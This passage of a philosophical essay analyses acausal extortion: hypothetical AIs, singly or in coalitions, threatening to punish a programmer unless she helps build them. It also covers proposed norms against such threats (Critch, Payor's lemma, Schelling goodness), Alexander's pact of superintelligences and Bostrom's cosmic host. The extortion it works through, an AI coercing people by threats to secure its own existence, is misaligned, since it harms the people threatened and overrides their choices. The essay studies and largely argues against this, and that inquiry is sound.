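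But cooperation could make extortion more profitable. Suppose each of the ten AIs gains 0.1 when a person helps, and punishing a person means a loss of 1. An AI acting alone would profit from a threat only if the person had more than a 91 percent chance of giving in. If all ten share the loss from one punishment, they gain 1 in total when the person helps, so a chance above 50 percent is enough. A coalition would put people who waver in more danger than the same AIs acting separately, though a person who would never give in is still not worth threatening.

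Interstice suggested there might be a general norm against extortion, because extortion leaves the agents collectively worse off than they could be. When a threat fails, the AI that carries it out uses resources that could have gone to something its partners valued. Horosphere thought an AI could use fewer resources by punishing people only in a small, random share of the possible worlds where it exists. But that would reduce the expected harm to the programmer in the same proportion, unless the AI made each punishment correspondingly larger.

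Another contributor considered coordination among people instead of AIs. Someone might help build an extorting AI for fear that others will build it anyway and leave them among its targets. The contributor argued that this fear makes sense only if people have already settled on building extorting AIs and no other kind, and that such a menacing aim would be unusually hard to agree on. Horosphere did not assume that anyone would choose this deliberately, and expected an AI to want to exist whatever its builders intended.

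### Norms among agents that never meet

If AIs can coordinate well enough to make a joint threat, they can presumably also agree on rules about threats. Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that such rules matter more than bargains between particular pairs of agents. He also argues that two civilisations can predict each other with less work by writing arguments about what the other will do than by running nested simulations of each other, as the usual account assumes. An argument can refer to itself without an endless regress.

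His example is Payor's lemma, a theorem of mathematical logic. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group keeps some norm. Suppose the members will keep it if they can prove the statement "if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true." The lemma shows that they will then keep the norm, without having to simulate one another. If there were a proof of *x*, there would also be a proof of the quoted statement, since anything true is true under any condition. The members would then keep the norm, making *x* true. This reasoning proves the quoted statement, so the members do keep the norm.

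A reviewer of the essay was unconvinced that this is the right model. Searching for proofs can take an impossible amount of computation, and nobody knows a natural way to extend the result beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer did expect that this kind of cooperation has some mathematical justification.

Critch thinks moral philosophy is the closest thing humans have to this process of working out what reflective beings in general would agree on. His main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. An AI that punished the programmer for an earlier choice would violate this norm.

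He also argues that most species that exist want to exist, so they would not agree to a rule against their existence. Horosphere's coalition might try to use this argument, but a rule that protects existing beings would protect the programmer before it did anything for A, and it wouldn't oblige anyone to create new beings.

A 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes the idea of a shared norm more precise with a thought experiment. Members of very different civilisations are asked whether some behaviour is good or bad, and all of them know that they are trying to give the same answer. They have no common history, so they would look for an answer supported by a short, general argument. For stealing, the argument is that any complex society needs some stable expectations about who controls which resources. An equally simple argument that stealing is good is hard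 to construct, and everyone can see this, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer. Extortion would probably be judged bad too, since it also makes it harder for others to plan.

The essay distinguishes between recognising such a norm, endorsing it and following it. The distinction matters to the programmer because an AI could know that most civilisations would call extortion bad and still practise it. Critch strongly suspects that these norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey automatically.

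### Alexander's pact of superintelligences

Alexander's essay goes further and tries to derive something like a moral law from bargaining alone. He published it on 1 April, during Passover, and joked that atheists should speculate about God only on April Fools' Day, when they can claim to be kidding.

Alexander begins with superintelligences that control different universes and can't communicate, but can work out what the others are like. They could trade favours one at a time, but a values handshake, in which each replaces its own values with an average of everyone's, is more efficient. He claims that joining this pact is always better for an AI than staying out, even from a selfish point of view, so every sane superintelligence joins.

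At this stage, powerful members might still count for more than weak ones. Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to explain why they might not. God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks a person for $5. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that she would pay after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only costs her money. But before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50. Alexander suggests that powerful AIs might reason in the same way and give weak members extra weight, because they could have been the weak ones. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians think morality requires.

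This step is weaker than it looks in the puzzle. Suppose one AI controls 91 units of resources and nine others control 1 unit each. If they share equally, each gets 10. An AI that didn't know which of the ten it was would expect 10 units on average with or without the agreement, so if it valued every unit equally, it would gain nothing by agreeing. The coin toss is different because the possible gain is far larger than the possible loss. Equal shares would appeal to an AI that cared much more about its first few units than about later ones. Bostrom thinks human values are like this, since people would much prefer one galaxy for certain to a 1 percent chance of a hundred, but AIs might not share that preference.

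In Alexander's story, the pact has several reasons to care about people who can't join as full members. Altruistic species will have created some of its members. Other species may later create a superintelligence that might refuse to join unless the pact had treated its creators well. The pact might also give people provisional membership, and reward those who act as it would wish by continuing their lives in a simulation after they die. Alexander compares this to the basilisk, but thinks the pact demands only that people be good. He assumes that the pact, being identical to the moral law, would enforce its wishes decently.

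That last assumption is hard to grant, because Roko's original AI was also supposed to be benevolent, and it punished people for the greater good. An agent that maximises total utility has no principle against such a punishment and would refrain only if it calculated that punishing did more harm than good. Alexander's pact would be reassuring if the agent always reached that conclusion, but he gives no argument that it would. He admits at the end that the truth may be more complicated and that he has not thought part of it through.

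### What a norm would do for the programmer

A norm against extortion would reduce the threats on every side, making the programmer safer and shrinking the imbalance between the threats. A practice of rewarding good conduct would instead raise the score of whatever the AIs considered good. Suppose that seven AIs demand help and three oppose it, each threatening a penalty of 1, and that a norm-keeping AI offers an expected reward of 5 to anyone who stays out. Staying out then scores −7 + 5 = −2, against −3 for helping. The AIs together now favour staying out by 1, so their influence adds to her reasons for following her conscience instead of cancelling out.

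Humans might not be covered by any such norm. Horosphere feared that it would protect only beings who can take part fluently in acausal bargaining, much as most people accept that animals suffer but leave them out of agreements because they can't argue with us. The reviewer of Critch's essay raised the same worry and added that our treatment of animals may already count as a breach that leaves other agents free to treat us the same way. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* argued that civilisations might agree that stealing from their own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. The essay answers that such civilisations would still recognise the broader norm, but this wouldn't protect outsiders unless recognising the norm also led to restraint.

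However, an AI that excludes humans can't be sure that more capable minds won't draw a higher line and exclude it too. Horosphere considered this reply and found it impossible to say whether it would worry a basilisk. But the programmer doesn't need to be confident that she is covered. Suppose a norm has a probability *c* of covering humans, and would stop every threat against her if it did. With seven AIs against three, the lean falls from 4 to 4 × (1 − *c*), and she can follow her conscience if *c* is above 25 percent. If all ten AIs were united, *c* would have to be above 70 percent.

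The most powerful AIs may also have the least to gain from keeping a norm. The usual argument for being kind to others is that they will be kind in return, but as the reviewer noted, this matters less to an agent that others can't threaten. Another of Critch's readers thought that even very powerful agents would be unsure how they ranked, which should make them more cooperative, but saw no reason why this uncertainty would exactly offset their power.

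Even if the norms exist and cover humans, they may not match the programmer's conscience. The reviewer imagined that most civilisations might, for unknown reasons, hate logarithmic spirals. More seriously, Bostrom argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of the universe. He argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, which would be better than humans at working out the host's norms and acting on them. He thinks the host would probably dislike delays that made it much more likely that nobody ever built one. If he is right, the cosmic norm could favour the option that the programmer's conscience opposes.

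In that case, Bostrom advises humility. He considers it unwise, and perhaps wrong, to insist that human norms must prevail at all costs, and he asks why our species should be better at finding moral truths than far more capable minds. This directly challenges the conscience policy. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) replies that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives of advanced AIs and aliens, and about how alike their thinking would be, need better grounding. Bostrom also concedes that, without any message from the host, people might have to rely on their own moral thinking to guess what it wants. Someone who took his advice would therefore still consult her conscience, but as evidence of what others think, and would try to imagine how her choice looked to them.

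How much the norms support her depends on how good that evidence is. Suppose the AIs that keep the norm give an expected reward of 10 to anyone who makes the choice it favours, and her conscience has a probability *m* of picking that choice. The reward then favours following her conscience by 10 × *m* − 10 × (1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.6, this adds 2 to her reasons for following it. If *m* is 0.5, it adds nothing, and if *m* is below 0.35, the reward counts against following her conscience by more than the 3 at stake in following it. Critch's argument gives her some reason to expect *m* to be above 0.5 for simple matters such as violence or theft, but whether to work on a particular AI is far less simple.

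### AIs that punish or reward the conscience policy

A possible AI might also punish people for ignoring threats. Imagine an AI, C, that punishes anyone who follows the conscience policy, whatever it leads them to do. Suppose the threats from A and B cancel at 10 each, as in the running example, and C's threat weighs 4. If the programmer declines to help A out of conscience, she scores 3 − 10 − 4 = −11. If she helps A out of fear, she scores −10. Balancing the threats against helping and declining is therefore not enough to free her to follow her conscience, because an AI can also threaten to punish her for how she decides.

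She could escape C's punishment without obeying A. If she weighed all the threats and then declined, she would not be following the conscience policy, so C would have no reason to punish her. She would score 3 − 10 = −7. C's threat would then change her reason for declining but not her action. This might suit C very well if it hoped to influence her later, since a person who weighs threats will give in when one is large enough.

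Another AI, D, could punish everyone who does *not* follow the conscience policy. If its threat also weighs 4, she scores −11 if she declines, whether she is following her conscience or has weighed the threats, and −14 if she helps A out of fear. Following her conscience again scores 3 higher than obeying. But this repeats the cancellation reply, and it still needs a reason to think that C and D have equal weight.

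Neither of them has much to gain from a person who really follows the policy, because their threats, like A's, don't change what she does. The same is true of an AI that offers rewards for following one's conscience. If she does it for the reward, she is no longer following the policy, and if she does it for its own sake, the AI is rewarding her for something she would have done anyway. Such AIs could influence only people still deciding whether to adopt the policy.

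That leaves AIs that would punish or reward people like her simply because they valued doing so. An AI with roughly human values might admire integrity, which gives a slight reason to expect more reward than punishment. But it would hardly admire every sincere person equally, since some people have sincerely believed they should do terrible things. It would have to judge her moral beliefs as well as whether she followed them, so, like the god in the atheist's wager, it would support her only if it shared her values.
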